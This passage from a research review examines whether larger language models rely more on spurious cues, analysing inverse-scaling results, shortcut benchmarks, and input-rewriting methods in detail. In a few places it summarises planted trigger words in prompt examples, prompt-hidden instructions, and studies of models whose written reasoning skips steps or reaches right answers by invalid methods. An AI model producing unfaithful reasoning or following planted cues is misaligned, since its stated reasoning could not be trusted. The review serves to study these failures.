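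Some of these curves are easy to misread. On NeQA, the smallest model did no better than guessing, and the largest still did worse than the smallest. In Modus Tollens, a test of logical inference, every correct answer is "yes", so the smallest model may have scored 100% just by tending to answer "yes". The 1B model also trained on only 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 780 billion for the others, so the first step in each row reflects a change in the amount of training data as well as in size.

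Adding one worked example to the prompt produced U-shaped or flat curves on the four tasks where performance still fell with model size. On NeQA, an example that also spelled out the reasoning raised PaLM-540B's accuracy to 89.0%. Some of the recoveries continued in later models. GPT-4 did well on Hindsight Neglect but scored below chance on the altered quotes. On a task about ignoring instructions hidden in the input, however, models first improved with size and then got worse.

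These reversals limit what one can infer from Tang's results, because the largest model in that study was OPT-13B. On Hindsight Neglect, PaLM performed worst at 8 billion parameters and had recovered fully by 540 billion. If performance with trigger words also follows a U-shaped curve, a test that stopped at 13 billion parameters could easily have covered only the part where performance falls.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Tang's size comparison on the models of 2025 or 2026. The nearest evidence is from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), which tested models that write out their reasoning before answering on the prize tasks. Longer reasoning rarely made these models do worse, but the study varied the length of the reasoning rather than the size of the model.

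Gema and colleagues also tested misleading examples. They constructed data in which students who studied more had better grades overall but worse grades within each subgroup. The models' typical error in predicting a student's grade was 0.2 to 0.25 when the examples came from that student's subgroup and 1.2 to 1.5 when they came from a different one. Longer reasoning didn't reduce the larger error. So examples could still mislead the models of 2025, at least when nothing in the prompt revealed the problem.

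Current models also get much more training in following instructions than OPT did. Jerry Wei and colleagues found that this training made PaLM better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" but less likely to follow swapped labels. Current models might therefore learn a planted trigger more easily but still not follow it when the review clearly contradicts it.

### Long answers on 115 benchmark problems

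Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, reports inverse scaling, where larger models do worse, on ordinary benchmarks without planted cues. Hakim gave 31 models 1,485 problems in mathematics, science, reading and common sense. On 115 of them, small models beat large ones by more than 5 points, with an average gap of 28.4 points. Hakim attributes this to large models giving long answers that introduce errors.

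The gap is hard to interpret because Hakim picked the 115 problems from the results themselves, and with few large models, chance alone would produce many such problems. Hakim reports 11 models with at least 70 billion parameters in the text, but the paper's list of models contains only four. If every model, whatever its size, has an independent 85% chance of solving each problem of a certain kind, at least one of four large models will fail on 48% of those problems. That lowers the large models' average on those problems to 75% or less and often creates a gap of more than 5 points. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, contains a similar warning about small samples. A net difference of five answers between two models is 0.45 points on a set of 1,109 questions but 25 points on a set of 20.

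To test the explanation, Hakim asked seven models for brief answers to the same 115 problems. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell by 3.1 points. Some of this would probably have happened with any change to the prompt, because Hakim had selected problems on which large models did badly with the original wording. Running the brief prompts on all 1,485 problems would have avoided this selection effect.

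The brief prompts also changed more than response length. For multiple-choice questions, the original prompt didn't specify an answer format, and the scoring program marked a response wrong if it couldn't find a clear choice. The brief prompt called for "just the letter" and one sentence of explanation. On the reading questions, where the original prompt already called for only "Yes" or "No", brevity didn't narrow the gap (23.5 points before, 24.3 after). The program also cut off answers at 512 tokens, which could penalise long answers even when the reasoning was sound. Hakim checked 200 random responses and found that the program had read 98.5% correctly, but a random sample is weak evidence about the 115 problems on which large models did unusually badly.

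Mathematics is the best case for Hakim's explanation, because the brief prompt asked for a shorter solution without specifying an answer format. With that prompt, a 13.1-point lead for the small models became a 7.7-point lead for the large ones. Even if long answers caused the original gap, that would be a different problem from reliance on word cues, because the instruction to be brief changes what the model writes without removing any words from the question.

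## Test suites of shortcuts for prompted language models

Tang and colleagues planted meaningless triggers in a prompt's examples. Other researchers have tested cues that models may have learned in earlier training, such as negation and word overlap, or that they meet during fine-tuning. Three such studies disagree about the effect of model size. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts. Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025) find in *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* that larger models are generally more robust. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) find in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* that a larger model may or may not be more robust.

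### Six shortcuts and four kinds of prompt

Yuan and colleagues built Shortcut Suite, a set of NLI tests with six kinds of cue. Its standard items are 3,000 MultiNLI pairs with the three labels in equal numbers. Three of the shortcut sets come from HANS and cover its three kinds of word overlap: lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent. The other three are altered versions of the standard items:

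| Shortcut | Source of the cue | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A negated truism at the end of the hypothesis | "and green is not red" |
| Position | A truism repeated five times before or after the text | "red is red and red is red and…" |
| Style | A premise in biblical English | "Thou and thy friends are not welcome here" |

The researchers used four prompts. The zero-shot prompt contains only the question, and the few-shot prompt adds three solved examples from MultiNLI. The other two are chain-of-thought versions of these, with an instruction to write out the reasoning before answering.

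Accuracy is one of five metrics. Semantic fidelity measures how close a response is in meaning to the prompt, and internal consistency is the share of responses in which a separate NLI model detects no contradiction between steps. Explanation quality is the average of these two. The fifth metric is the tested model's stated confidence, which rarely fell below 60% and was often far above its accuracy. The consistency scores may be unreliable, because the NLI model could also be relying on shortcuts.

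### Does the size claim hold?

The main evidence on size comes from three Llama 2 Chat models. The two HANS columns below are averages over the three HANS-based sets.

| Prompt | Model | Standard (%) | HANS, overlap helps (%) | HANS, overlap misleads (%) | Negation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 7B | 42.1 | 70.1 | 37.3 | 37.7 |
| | 13B | 54.3 | 98.2 | 16.3 | 54.6 |
| | 70B | 57.7 | 68.8 | 43.1 | 52.4 |
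| Few-shot | 7B | 40.2 | 58.6 | 56.0 | 37.0 |
| | 13B | 59.1 | 92.4 | 24.3 | 50.3 |
| | 70B | 57.8 | 99.8 | 2.8 | 45.2 |
| Chain of thought | 7B | 48.0 | 65.8 | 40.7 | 43.8 |
| | 13B | 56.3 | 55.4 | 57.7 | 49.2 |
| | 70B | 60.3 | 72.0 | 46.6 | 56.6 |
| Few-shot chain of thought | 7B | 43.8 | 70.9 | 38.2 | 39.3 |
| | 13B | 60.6 | 65.7 | 40.3 | 47.5 |
| | 70B | 70.9 | 75.0 | 52.9 | 58.5 |

With few-shot prompts, accuracy on the misleading overlap items falls steeply with size, from 56.0% for the 7B model to 2.8% for the 70B model. But the 7B model wasn't good at the task either. The two HANS scores average 57% for the 7B model, 58% for the 13B and 51% for the 70B, while a model that always gives the same answer gets 50%. None of the three could tell the two kinds of item apart well, so the main change with size was in how often they answered "entailment" by default.

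With zero-shot prompts, the claim that larger models lean more on spurious word cues doesn't hold for these models. The 70B model did best on the misleading items and the 13B model did worst.

The solved examples may have caused much of the few-shot decline. Yuan and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo by taking the examples from the shortcut sets instead of MultiNLI. Accuracy on the misleading lexical-overlap items rose from 38.7% to 90.3%. In their results, the model did better with these examples than with none on seven of the nine shortcut test sets, although they write that it did worse. They didn't repeat the test on Llama 2, so we don't know whether the 70B model would have recovered too.

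In the negation results, the apparent effect of model size depends on the measure. In zero-shot prompting, the added truism lowered accuracy by 4.4 points for the 7B model and 5.3 points for the 70B model, so the larger model looks slightly more affected. But with three labels, chance is 33.3%, and the 7B model started only 8.8 points above it. The 7B model retained 50% of its above-chance accuracy and the 70B model retained 78%, so by this measure the larger model is less affected. With few-shot prompts, the drop grows with model size (3.2, 8.8 and 12.6 points), but the retained share shows no trend (53%, 66% and 49%).

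Llama 3 provides better evidence for the claim. With zero-shot prompts, the 8B model scored 40.1% on the misleading constituent items and the 70B model scored 11.1%. The 70B model was just 5 points better on the matching items, where the shortcut helps, so it was worse on constituent items overall. But on the misleading lexical-overlap items, the 70B model scored 96.8% and the 8B model 89.2%.

A test on film reviews suggests the opposite. Adding the negated truisms to reviews from SST-2 lowered the score of Llama 2 7B by 8.0 points, 13B by 4.1 and 70B by 0.7. All three models scored 84% to 88% on the ordinary reviews, so this comparison is more informative than one between models close to chance.

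The negation items are also flawed because one of the six added phrases, "and history never change", isn't a truism. A strict reader could reasonably answer "neutral" when a premise supports the rest of the hypothesis but not a claim about history. GPT-4 lost 31.3 points on this set in zero-shot prompting. It also answered "contradiction" more often, which suggests that it reacted to the negation, but strict reading may account for some of the loss.

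### Several cues in one item

Sun and colleagues argue that recent models cope better with single cues but still fail when several point to the same wrong answer. To find suitable cues, they gave GPT-5.1 sets of NLI items with equal numbers of each label and looked for features that made it favour one answer. They chose five that favoured "entailment":

- a hypothesis more than five words shorter than the premise
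- a speculative word such as "might"
- word overlap above 0.8
- a high score for similarity of meaning
- "he" together with an occupation in which most workers are men

One item, shortened here, has the premise "Morgan is a plumber. He builds furniture to save costs, using recycled wood" and the hypothesis "He might build furniture to save costs." The right answer is "entailment", as the cues suggest.

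The researchers generated such items from templates that each combine a unisex name, one of 87 male-dominated occupations and a speculative word with a pair of verb phrases. The first phrase entails the second in half of the 200 pairs and contradicts it in the other half. GPT-4o helped write the pairs, and three of the researchers checked them. A program then kept only the items that met the thresholds for length, overlap and similarity.

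The neutral items instead leave "he" out of the premise, as in "Morgan is a plumber, builds furniture…", but keep it in the hypothesis. Since Morgan could be a woman, the intended answer is "neutral". MB-Ben-5 has 6,000 items with all five cues, and MB-Ben-3 has 6,000 with a random three of the five.

The table shows zero-shot accuracy, followed by the drop and retained share from MultiNLI to MB-Ben-5.

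| Model | MultiNLI (%) | HANS (%) | MB-Ben-3 (%) | MB-Ben-5 (%) | Drop (points) | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8 | 65.5 | 49.6 | 34.2 | 38.6 | 2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.6 | 73.7 | 71.8 | 46.7 | 35.9 | 27% |
| Qwen3 235B | 86.3 | 76.2 | 68.6 | 53.2 | 33.1 | 38% |

The size effect holds under this measure too. The largest model has the smallest drop and keeps the largest share, while the 8B model ends up almost at chance. But the three models come from different developers, and the two larger ones don't always rank in the same order. Gemma does better than Qwen on MB-Ben-3, and also on MB-Ben-5 when the prompt includes examples (59.6% against 56.9%). Qwen3 235B uses only 22 billion of its parameters for each token, so in that respect it is no larger than Gemma. In a cleaner comparison of Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the average probability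 they gave to "entailment" on MB-Ben-5 fell slightly with size.

The low scores probably overstate how badly the cues mislead these models. Many readers would assume that "he" refers to Morgan, which would make "entailment" a sensible answer to the neutral items. A model that always read them this way and got everything else right would score 66.7%. This reading can't explain all the errors, because models also made many on the contradictions, where it is clear who the pronoun refers to.

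The extra fall from three cues to five may not be due only to the number of cues. The occupation cue was the strongest in the initial tests, where GPT-5.1 answered "entailment" on 58.9% of items with that cue, compared with 39% to 43% for the other four. Every MB-Ben-5 item contains the occupation cue, but random selection would put it in only about three fifths of MB-Ben-3 items.

Sun and colleagues also tried four ways to reduce bias without retraining the models. One of them, batch calibration, estimates how strongly a model favours each label across many inputs and corrects for it. The best method for each model raised zero-shot accuracy on MB-Ben-5 by 7.7 points for Llama 8B, 5.5 for Gemma 27B and 1.6 for Qwen 235B. The gains shrank as model size increased, the opposite of what one would expect if larger models relied more on these cues.

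### Cues learned in fine-tuning

Zhou and colleagues added cues to training data and fine-tuned BERT and three Llama models on it. Their benchmark has seven shortcuts in three classes. Occurrence shortcuts are a single word ("honestly"), a set of 15 phrases with a similar meaning, or a sentence that names a country instead of a city. Style shortcuts are formal or casual language, and imitations of Shakespeare or Hemingway. Concept shortcuts come from beer reviews, where the task is to predict the palate rating. The cue is either that the review comments on aroma rather than appearance, or the opinion it expresses about aroma.

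They inserted "honestly" into none of the one-star Yelp reviews, 25% of the two-star reviews, and so on up to 100% of the five-star reviews. The anti-shortcut test set reverses these rates. The table gives the drop in macro-F1, multiplied by 100.

| Data and cue | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp: "honestly" | 31.0 | 4.2 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
| Yelp: similar phrases | 20.3 | 5.9 | 14.2 | 1.0 |
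| Yelp: country or city | 33.4 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| Yelp: formal or casual | 21.5 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 25.1 |
| Yelp: author's style | 33.4 | 5.4 | 13.4 | 8.4 |
| Emotions: "honestly" | 48.1 | 32.0 | 11.0 | 22.9 |
| Emotions: similar phrases | 33.7 | 8.4 | 2.3 | 19.1 |
| Emotions: country or city | 42.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Emotions: formal or casual | 49.1 | 35.9 | 35.6 | 31.5 |
| Emotions: author's style | 45.1 | 31.3 | 34.0 | 36.7 |
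| Beer: aroma or appearance | 12.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Beer: opinion of aroma | 21.1 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 22.6 |

The Llama models had a smaller drop than BERT in 33 of 36 comparisons. Llama 2 13B had a larger drop than Llama 2 7B on eight of the twelve tests, including both Yelp style shortcuts, and a clearly smaller drop on three.

The 13B model's 56-point drop for "honestly" is the most dramatic figure, but it wasn't statistically significant, so the model's results must have varied widely between runs. The two Yelp style drops were significant. For formal and casual language, the 7B model's score fell from 0.648 to 0.618 and the 13B model's from 0.517 to 0.417. Taking 0.2 as a rough chance level for five ratings, the 7B model kept 93% of its above-chance score and the 13B model 68%, so the larger model lost more by either measure. But the 13B model also did much worse on ordinary reviews,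 so it may have learned the task less well, perhaps because the training settings suited it less.

Exceptions in the training data again made a large difference. When Zhou and colleagues reduced all the insertion rates for "honestly" in the emotion data by a fifth, BERT lost 31 points of accuracy instead of 71. When they reduced the rates by two fifths, it lost less than 6 points.

A2R, a much smaller model with 2 million parameters, did better than all three Llamas on the Yelp country-or-city cue, where its score dropped by only 0.4 points. It selects relevant sentences before it classifies a text, and the drop was probably small because it could leave out the sentence with the place name. It could not avoid the cue this way when the whole review was in a misleading style, and its scores there dropped by 32 and 36 points. A2R also scored well below BERT on ordinary reviews, so selecting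 sentences reduced its accuracy there.

### Why the answers differ

| Study | Models compared | Cue | Adaptation | Measure | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Llama 2 7B and 70B | Negation in NLI | Zero-shot prompt | Drop; retained share | Larger model slightly worse by drop, better by retained share |
| Yuan and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B | Word overlap | Few-shot prompt | Accuracy on misleading items | Larger models worse |
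| Sun and colleagues | Llama 8B, Gemma 27B and Qwen 235B | Five combined cues | Zero-shot prompt | Drop and retained share | Larger models better |
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama 2 7B and 13B | Occurrence, style and concept | Fine-tuning on data with the cue | Drop in macro-F1 | Larger model worse on eight of twelve tests |

The larger models tended to do better when they only had to ignore a cue in a task they could already do, as with negation in film reviews. They had no consistent advantage when the training data rewarded relying on the cue, as in the fine-tuning experiments. Llama 3's poor result on constituents doesn't fit this pattern, because its prompt contained no examples that could have taught it the shortcut.

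### Reasoning before the answer

Yuan and colleagues recommend chain-of-thought prompting as a remedy. It helped Llama 2 70B most when the prompt also contained examples. Accuracy on the misleading overlap items rose from 2.8% to 52.9%, while accuracy on the helpful ones fell from 99.8% to 75.0%, raising the average of the two from 51% to 64%. With this prompt, the 70B model also scored highest of the three models in every column of the table, so larger size no longer appeared to hurt performance.

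Some of the other gains overstate the improvement. When prompted to reason without examples, Llama 2 13B improved by 40.9 points on the misleading constituent items but lost 42.0 points on the helpful ones. It answered "entailment" less often but was no better at distinguishing the items where that answer was correct.

Models can also follow the shortcut when they write out their reasoning. One item has the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" and the hypothesis "The professor recommended the bankers." Gemini Pro wrote that the hypothesis restated the same idea, and wrongly answered "entailment". But reasoning reduced GPT-4's drop on the negation set from 31.3 points to 23.0, and reasoning with solved examples reduced it to 15.7.

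Sun and colleagues tested more recent models on MB-Ben with their built-in reasoning switched off and on:

| Accuracy (%) | MB-Ben-3, off | MB-Ben-3, on | MB-Ben-5, off | MB-Ben-5, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 68.6 | 71.4 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5 | 81.7 | 54.7 | 56.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7 | 87.9 | 55.8 | 57.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | 81.9 | 82.3 | 61.1 | 63.4 |

Reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score by 17 points on MB-Ben-3, but it raised no model's score by more than 2.3 points on MB-Ben-5. Sun and colleagues conclude that reasoning isn't worth its cost as a remedy. The disputed pronoun makes that conclusion doubtful, because a model that reasonably took "he" to be the person in the premise wouldn't reach the intended answer by reasoning more. That reading allows a score of at most 66.7%, and Claude scored 63.4%. Asking people to label the neutral items would show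 how much of the remaining error comes from the models rather than from the pronoun.

Training can also teach a model to skip the reasoning. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes models trained on problems of the form (*a* − *b*) × *c*, where the answer is the remainder after division by 38. If *c* is 0, the answer is 0 whatever *a* and *b* are, so a model can skip the subtraction. Throughout training, the models relied more on skipping the subtraction when *c* offered a shortcut of this kind.

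*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar problem in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters that learned to answer questions about what people in a story believe. Training on data with shortcuts made them perform worse on other datasets, whether or not they learned to reason first. Their written reasoning was also worse than that of models prompted to reason without this training. On a dataset without shortcuts, the larger model scored 89.1% after training with reasoning, compared with 83.0% for the smaller one.

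Newer models still take shortcuts in the broader sense of reaching a right answer with an invalid method. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) compares successive versions of GPT, Gemini Pro and Claude Opus on science questions. The shortcut rate fell with each version of GPT and Gemini Pro, but these models still took shortcuts in 13% to 37% of their solutions. Claude Opus's rate fell up to Opus 4.7, then rose with Opus 4.8, which was also less accurate.

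## Rewriting the input before classification, and who gains from it

Sun and colleagues tried to correct a model's preference for one answer after the model had processed a text full of cues. Another approach is to rewrite the text first to remove some of the cues. If larger models rely more on spurious cues, they should gain more from this rewriting than smaller models do.

Six studies from 2020 to 2025 tested ways of rewriting a model's input, but none reports that larger models gain more because of dataset bias. Two tested only one classifier. Three compared smaller and larger models. The larger models gained less on average in two of these, and size had no consistent effect in the third. The link between size, dataset bias and the gain from rewriting is therefore an inference, and several other factors could make one model gain more than another.

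### Replacing noun phrases with letters

In "I like eating apples", the sentiment doesn't depend on who is eating or what they eat. Peng and Sun (2023), in *NormNet*, argue that noun phrases often fill slots in this way, and that a model trained on such sentences may learn to associate "apples" itself with praise. Their program, NormNet, replaces many noun phrases with the letters "A" to "Z" before another model classifies the text:

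1. An off-the-shelf language tool finds the noun phrases.
2. For each phrase, NormNet hides every occurrence and asks ERNIE-Gram, a language model trained to fill in hidden phrases, how probable the original words were.
3. If the words were improbable enough, NormNet replaces them with a letter, using the same letter for every occurrence.

The score in the second step is

*s* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*t*),

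where the sum runs over the *N* hidden tokens and *p*(*t*) is the probability of each one given the rest of the sentence. A one-token phrase with a probability of 0.5 scores 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.01 scores 4.6. In one of Peng and Sun's examples, Prof. Zhang visits a company and then has lunch. The name is hard to predict, so it becomes "A", while "lunch" is easy to predict after "had" and stays.

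Peng and Sun used ERNIE-Gram without further training and set only the threshold, choosing it so that NormNet would replace 70% of the named entities (such as people and places) in the training data. NormNet doesn't use the labels, so it removes a spurious cue only if the cue happens to be a noun phrase that is hard to predict. It leaves "not" in place, and it preserves much of the word overlap in NLI because it replaces a phrase that occurs in both sentences with the same letter. It can also remove information that the task requires. In an invented pair, "The spaniel slept" entails "The dog slept", but the entailment is lost if the sentences become "A slept" and "B slept".

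Peng and Sun fine-tuned BERT-base to classify texts by filling a blank in a prompt with a word such as "positive". They edited the training texts as well as the test texts, so their method also changed the model, unlike input editing in the strict sense. They tested three tasks: judging the sentiment towards one aspect of a restaurant, deciding whether two texts mean the same, and NLI. The table shows accuracy without and with NormNet.

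| Task | Trained on | Tested on the same dataset (%) | Tested on the other dataset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect sentiment | Rest14 | 84.58 → 84.97 | 69.53 → 72.21 |
| | MAMS | 83.17 → 83.28 | 81.16 → 84.01 |
| Text similarity | MRPC | 84.56 → 85.87 | 69.52 → 72.11 |
| | QQP | 90.27 → 90.65 | 68.54 → 72.32 |
| NLI | RTE | 67.17 → 68.51 | 30.33 → 32.48 |
| | MultiNLI | 83.62 → 84.21 | 44.04 → 46.57 |

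The gains were at most 1.3 points on the dataset used for training and between 2.2 and 3.8 points on the other one. Larger gains on the other dataset would be expected if NormNet removed spurious cues, because a cue learned from one dataset is more likely to fail in another. But Peng and Sun offer a different explanation, that the letters make texts from different sources look alike. Some of the gains are also less impressive than they seem. Even with NormNet, the model trained on RTE scored below chance on MultiNLI. When models were trained on QQP and tested on MRPC, ordinary fine-tuning without a prompt or any editing scored 70.83%, so NormNet beat the better unedited model by only 1.5 points.

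The best evidence about cues comes from individual errors. BERT misclassified the sentiment towards the coffee in "The coffee is ok, but the service is slow", which the dataset labels neutral. In the Rest14 training data, "coffee" occurs only in positive examples. When NormNet changed the opening to "A is ok", the model classified it correctly. In QQP, "biomedical engineering" occurs in 37 pairs with the same meaning and 7 other pairs. Gardner and colleagues' test, with an expected share of one half, gives a *z* of about 4.5 for this imbalance, just below their threshold of about 5.

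Peng and Sun picked these examples from the errors NormNet corrected, and they don't report how many correct answers it changed to wrong ones. They found that replacing 90% of named entities gave slightly lower accuracy than replacing 80%. They suggest that some of the additional words replaced, such as "sunshine", carried useful information about sentiment.

These results are not direct evidence about the effect of model size, because BERT-base was the only classifier tested. Peng and Sun list the lack of tests on GPT-type models as a limitation and attribute it to cost.

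### Adding a simpler text or changing the prompt

An editor can also keep the original text and add a rewritten version. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Pre-trained Language Model with Lexical Simplification*, did this with a program that puts nouns in the singular and verbs in their basic form, then replaces rare words with more common synonyms. "Rarely has leukemia looked so shimmering and benign" becomes "Rarely have cancer look so shining and gentle". BERT misclassified the original as praise but labeled it correctly when given both versions. The paper aims to make models less sensitive to the choice of synonym and doesn't discuss dataset bias.

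Bao and colleagues compared BERT-base (110 million parameters) with ELECTRA-large (340 million) on three review datasets, a news-topic dataset, and SUBJ, which tests whether a sentence is subjective. They trained and tested both models on the two versions.

| Accuracy (%) | SST-2 | MR | CR | SUBJ | AG News | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 92.4 | 86.1 | 90.0 | 97.3 | 94.2 | 92.0 |
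| BERT-base, simplified text added | 93.5 | 88.1 | 90.8 | 98.0 | 95.0 | 93.1 |
| ELECTRA-large | 96.7 | 90.0 | 94.3 | 97.4 | 94.6 | 94.6 |
| ELECTRA-large, simplified text added | 97.5 | 91.4 | 94.5 | 98.1 | 95.3 | 95.3 |

The average gain was 1.1 points for BERT-base and 0.7 for ELECTRA-large. This is the opposite of what the inference predicts, but BERT-base also had more errors to correct. Simplification removed nearly the same share of each model's original errors, a net 14% for BERT-base and 13% for ELECTRA-large. The models also differ in their pre-training. BERT's accuracy on MR without simplification is 86.1% in one of the paper's tables and 86.4% in the others, and using the higher figure would bring the two gains even closer.

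The gain depended on keeping the original text alongside the simplified version. When BERT-base received only the simplified text, its accuracy rose by 0.1 points on MR and fell by 0.3 on SST-2. Bao and colleagues suggest that simplification loses part of the meaning. If so, including the original text gave the model the meaning that simplification lost, but it also left any spurious cues in place.

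A third method leaves the test text alone and edits the rest of the prompt. In *TEMPERA* (2022), Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a program to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. For each test text, it makes a series of edits, which can move, repeat or delete phrases in the instruction, swap the worked examples, or change the label words, for instance from "positive" and "negative" to "great" and "terrible".

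After each edit, the program's reward is the change in a score, *r*ₜ = *s*ₜ − *s*ₜ₋₁. The score rises with the log probability of the correct label and falls with that of the likeliest wrong one. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the rewards add up to the final score minus the initial score, so the program learns to make edits that improve the prompt as a whole. It needs the correct labels only during training, which uses 16 examples per label.

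Zhang and colleagues also trained a version that uses the same edits for every text, to isolate the value of editing the prompt for each one. On AG News, the version that adapts to each text scored 84.3%, and the fixed version scored 81.3%. The adaptive version led by only 0.8 points on MR and scored 0.1 points lower on SST-2. All these tests used RoBERTa-large as the classifier, so they don't compare model sizes.

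TEMPERA could help against the planted triggers that Tang and colleagues studied, because it can swap out the worked examples that contain them. But Zhang and colleagues didn't test it on prompts with planted triggers, and its reward doesn't favour removing a cue that usually helps.

### Rewriting by a language model

In *Learning to Rewrite Prompts for Bootstrapping LLMs on Downstream Tasks*, Zhou, Xiang and colleagues (2025) used one language model to rewrite inputs for another, mainly for German-to-English translation. To train the rewriter, they had the translating model turn English reference translations back into German. The rewriter then learned to convert the original German into this back-translated German, on the theory that the translating model handles its own phrasing best. A filter kept the original sentence if the rewritten one differed too much from it.

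For classification, the same model rewrote the questions and answered them. With rewriting, average accuracy across language-understanding tasks rose from 57.9% to 59.0% for LLaMA 7B and from 56.4% to 57.1% for Flan-Alpaca. The paper doesn't compare different sizes of the answering model, and its authors acknowledge not testing larger ones such as GPT-3.5.

These gains may come partly from information about the correct labels. The researchers told the rewriter to make positive reviews more positive and negative reviews more negative. The paper doesn't explain how they chose the instruction for an unlabelled test review. If they used the correct label, rewriting would raise accuracy even in a model that didn't rely on spurious cues.

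The translation results are more useful here because they show how much translation quality depends on the rewriter. The same model did all the translation, and quality is scored with BLEU, which measures similarity to a reference translation.

| Rewriter | IT | Medical | Law | Koran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.75 | 31.67 | 24.21 | 12.37 |
| Tiny mBART (60 million parameters) | 26.23 | 29.36 | 23.32 | 11.20 |
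| mT5 (220 million) | 26.90 | 32.25 | 26.83 | 11.90 |
| mBART (406 million) | 28.06 | 34.57 | 26.94 | 12.51 |

The smallest rewriting model made the translations worse in all four subjects, while the largest improved them in all four. So if a small and a large model each rewrote their own inputs, the large one could gain more just because it is better at rewriting.

In *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by using the same 7-billion-parameter rewriter for three classifiers. They fine-tuned BERT and T5-Large and prompted Falcon-7B with 16 examples. They tested the classifiers on sentiment, toxicity and news topics, using texts unlike the training texts. The rewriter produced four new versions of each text, and the final answer combined the classifier's predictions on these and the original.

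Each figure in the table is the average change in accuracy over the three tasks, in percentage points. For comparison, two simpler programs inserted or substituted words at random positions.

| Classifier | Words inserted | Words substituted | Paraphrased | Rewritten to resemble training texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.3 | −0.5 | +4.8 | +4.5 |
| T5-Large | −0.8 | −1.9 | +3.4 | +2.7 |
| Falcon-7B | −1.2 | −1.5 | −0.1 | −0.7 |

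Here too, the larger classifiers gained less. O'Brien and colleagues say it's unclear whether the cause is architecture, the amount of pre-training text or something else. Falcon's results are especially hard to interpret because without rewriting it scored only 25.9% on the four news topics, about the same as guessing. BERT and T5 could both do that task, and rewriting the input to be more like the training texts helped T5 slightly more (1.3 points against BERT's 1.2).

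Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, applied the same kind of rewriting to inputs for two Llama 2 models and for Mixtral, which has about 45 billion parameters. They used four datasets: PromptRobust and AdvGLUE++, which contain deliberately altered wording or spelling; Flipkart, which consists of product reviews; and DDXPlus, which tests medical diagnosis.

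| Change in accuracy (points) | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptRobust (SST-2) | −0.4 | +3.5 | −11.0 |
| AdvGLUE++ | +7.6 | −1.2 | +5.8 |
| Flipkart | −4.0 | −0.5 | +4.3 |
| DDXPlus | about +2 | −5.0 | +4.0 |

The 13B model did better than the 7B model on two benchmarks and worse on the other two, so size had no consistent effect. The samples were small, with 300 Flipkart reviews and 100 medical cases. The paper gives the 7B model's accuracy on DDXPlus after rewriting as 60%, which is probably a misprint for 16%. Its recall was 16%, and accuracy and recall are identical everywhere else in that set of results. Yang and colleagues suggest that a larger model may be better at rephrasing noisy text, but that would not show whether it relied more on spurious cues.

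### Repaired and broken answers

An overall gain combines two effects of editing: it repairs some wrong answers and breaks some correct ones. Let *e* be the model's error rate on the original texts, *r* the share of its errors that the edit repairs, and *d* the share of its correct answers that the edit breaks. Then

edit gain = *e* · *r* − (1 − *e*) · *d*.

Here are two invented models tested on the same 2,000 texts:

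| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, *e* | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Share of errors repaired, *r* | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Share of correct answers broken, *d* | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| Answers repaired | 60 of 400 | 40 of 200 |
| Answers broken | 48 of 1,600 | 9 of 1,800 |
| Edit gain | 12 answers (0.6 points) | 31 answers (1.55 points) |

The edit corrects fewer of the large model's wrong answers than the small model's, but it also makes far fewer of its correct answers wrong, so the large model gains more than twice as much. If the edit made 3% of the large model's correct answers wrong, as it does for the small model, the large model would lose 0.7 points. A larger gain therefore doesn't show that a model relied more on the removed words.

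The formula also shows why editing becomes harder to justify as models improve. An edit raises accuracy only if *r*/*d* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. At a 20% error rate, the share of errors repaired must be more than 4 times the share of correct answers broken. At 10%, it must be more than 9 times as large, and at 5%, more than 19 times.

One response is to edit only the texts on which the model is unsure, since it probably makes more errors there. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with BERT. On sentiment, rewriting 57% of the texts raised accuracy by 4.3 points, compared with 5.1 points for rewriting all of them. The selection saved a good deal of computation, but the smaller gain means that rewriting the skipped texts would have fixed more errors than it introduced.

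Even careful rewriting can change many of a classifier's predictions. Anschütz, Mosca and Groh (2024), in *Simpler becomes Harder*, gave classifiers original sentences in English, German and Italian, along with simplified versions that people had written or matched to them. The predictions for the two versions differed about 20% of the time on average, and up to 50% of the time for English news. Stronger simplification changed more predictions, but in one example, just replacing "conference" with "science meeting" changed the emotion a model detected.

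Anschütz and colleagues measured consistency, not accuracy, so their results don't show how many of the changes were repairs. With two possible labels, though, the numbers of repaired and broken answers follow from the share of predictions that change, *c*, and the edit gain, *g*. Every change is either a repair or a break, so

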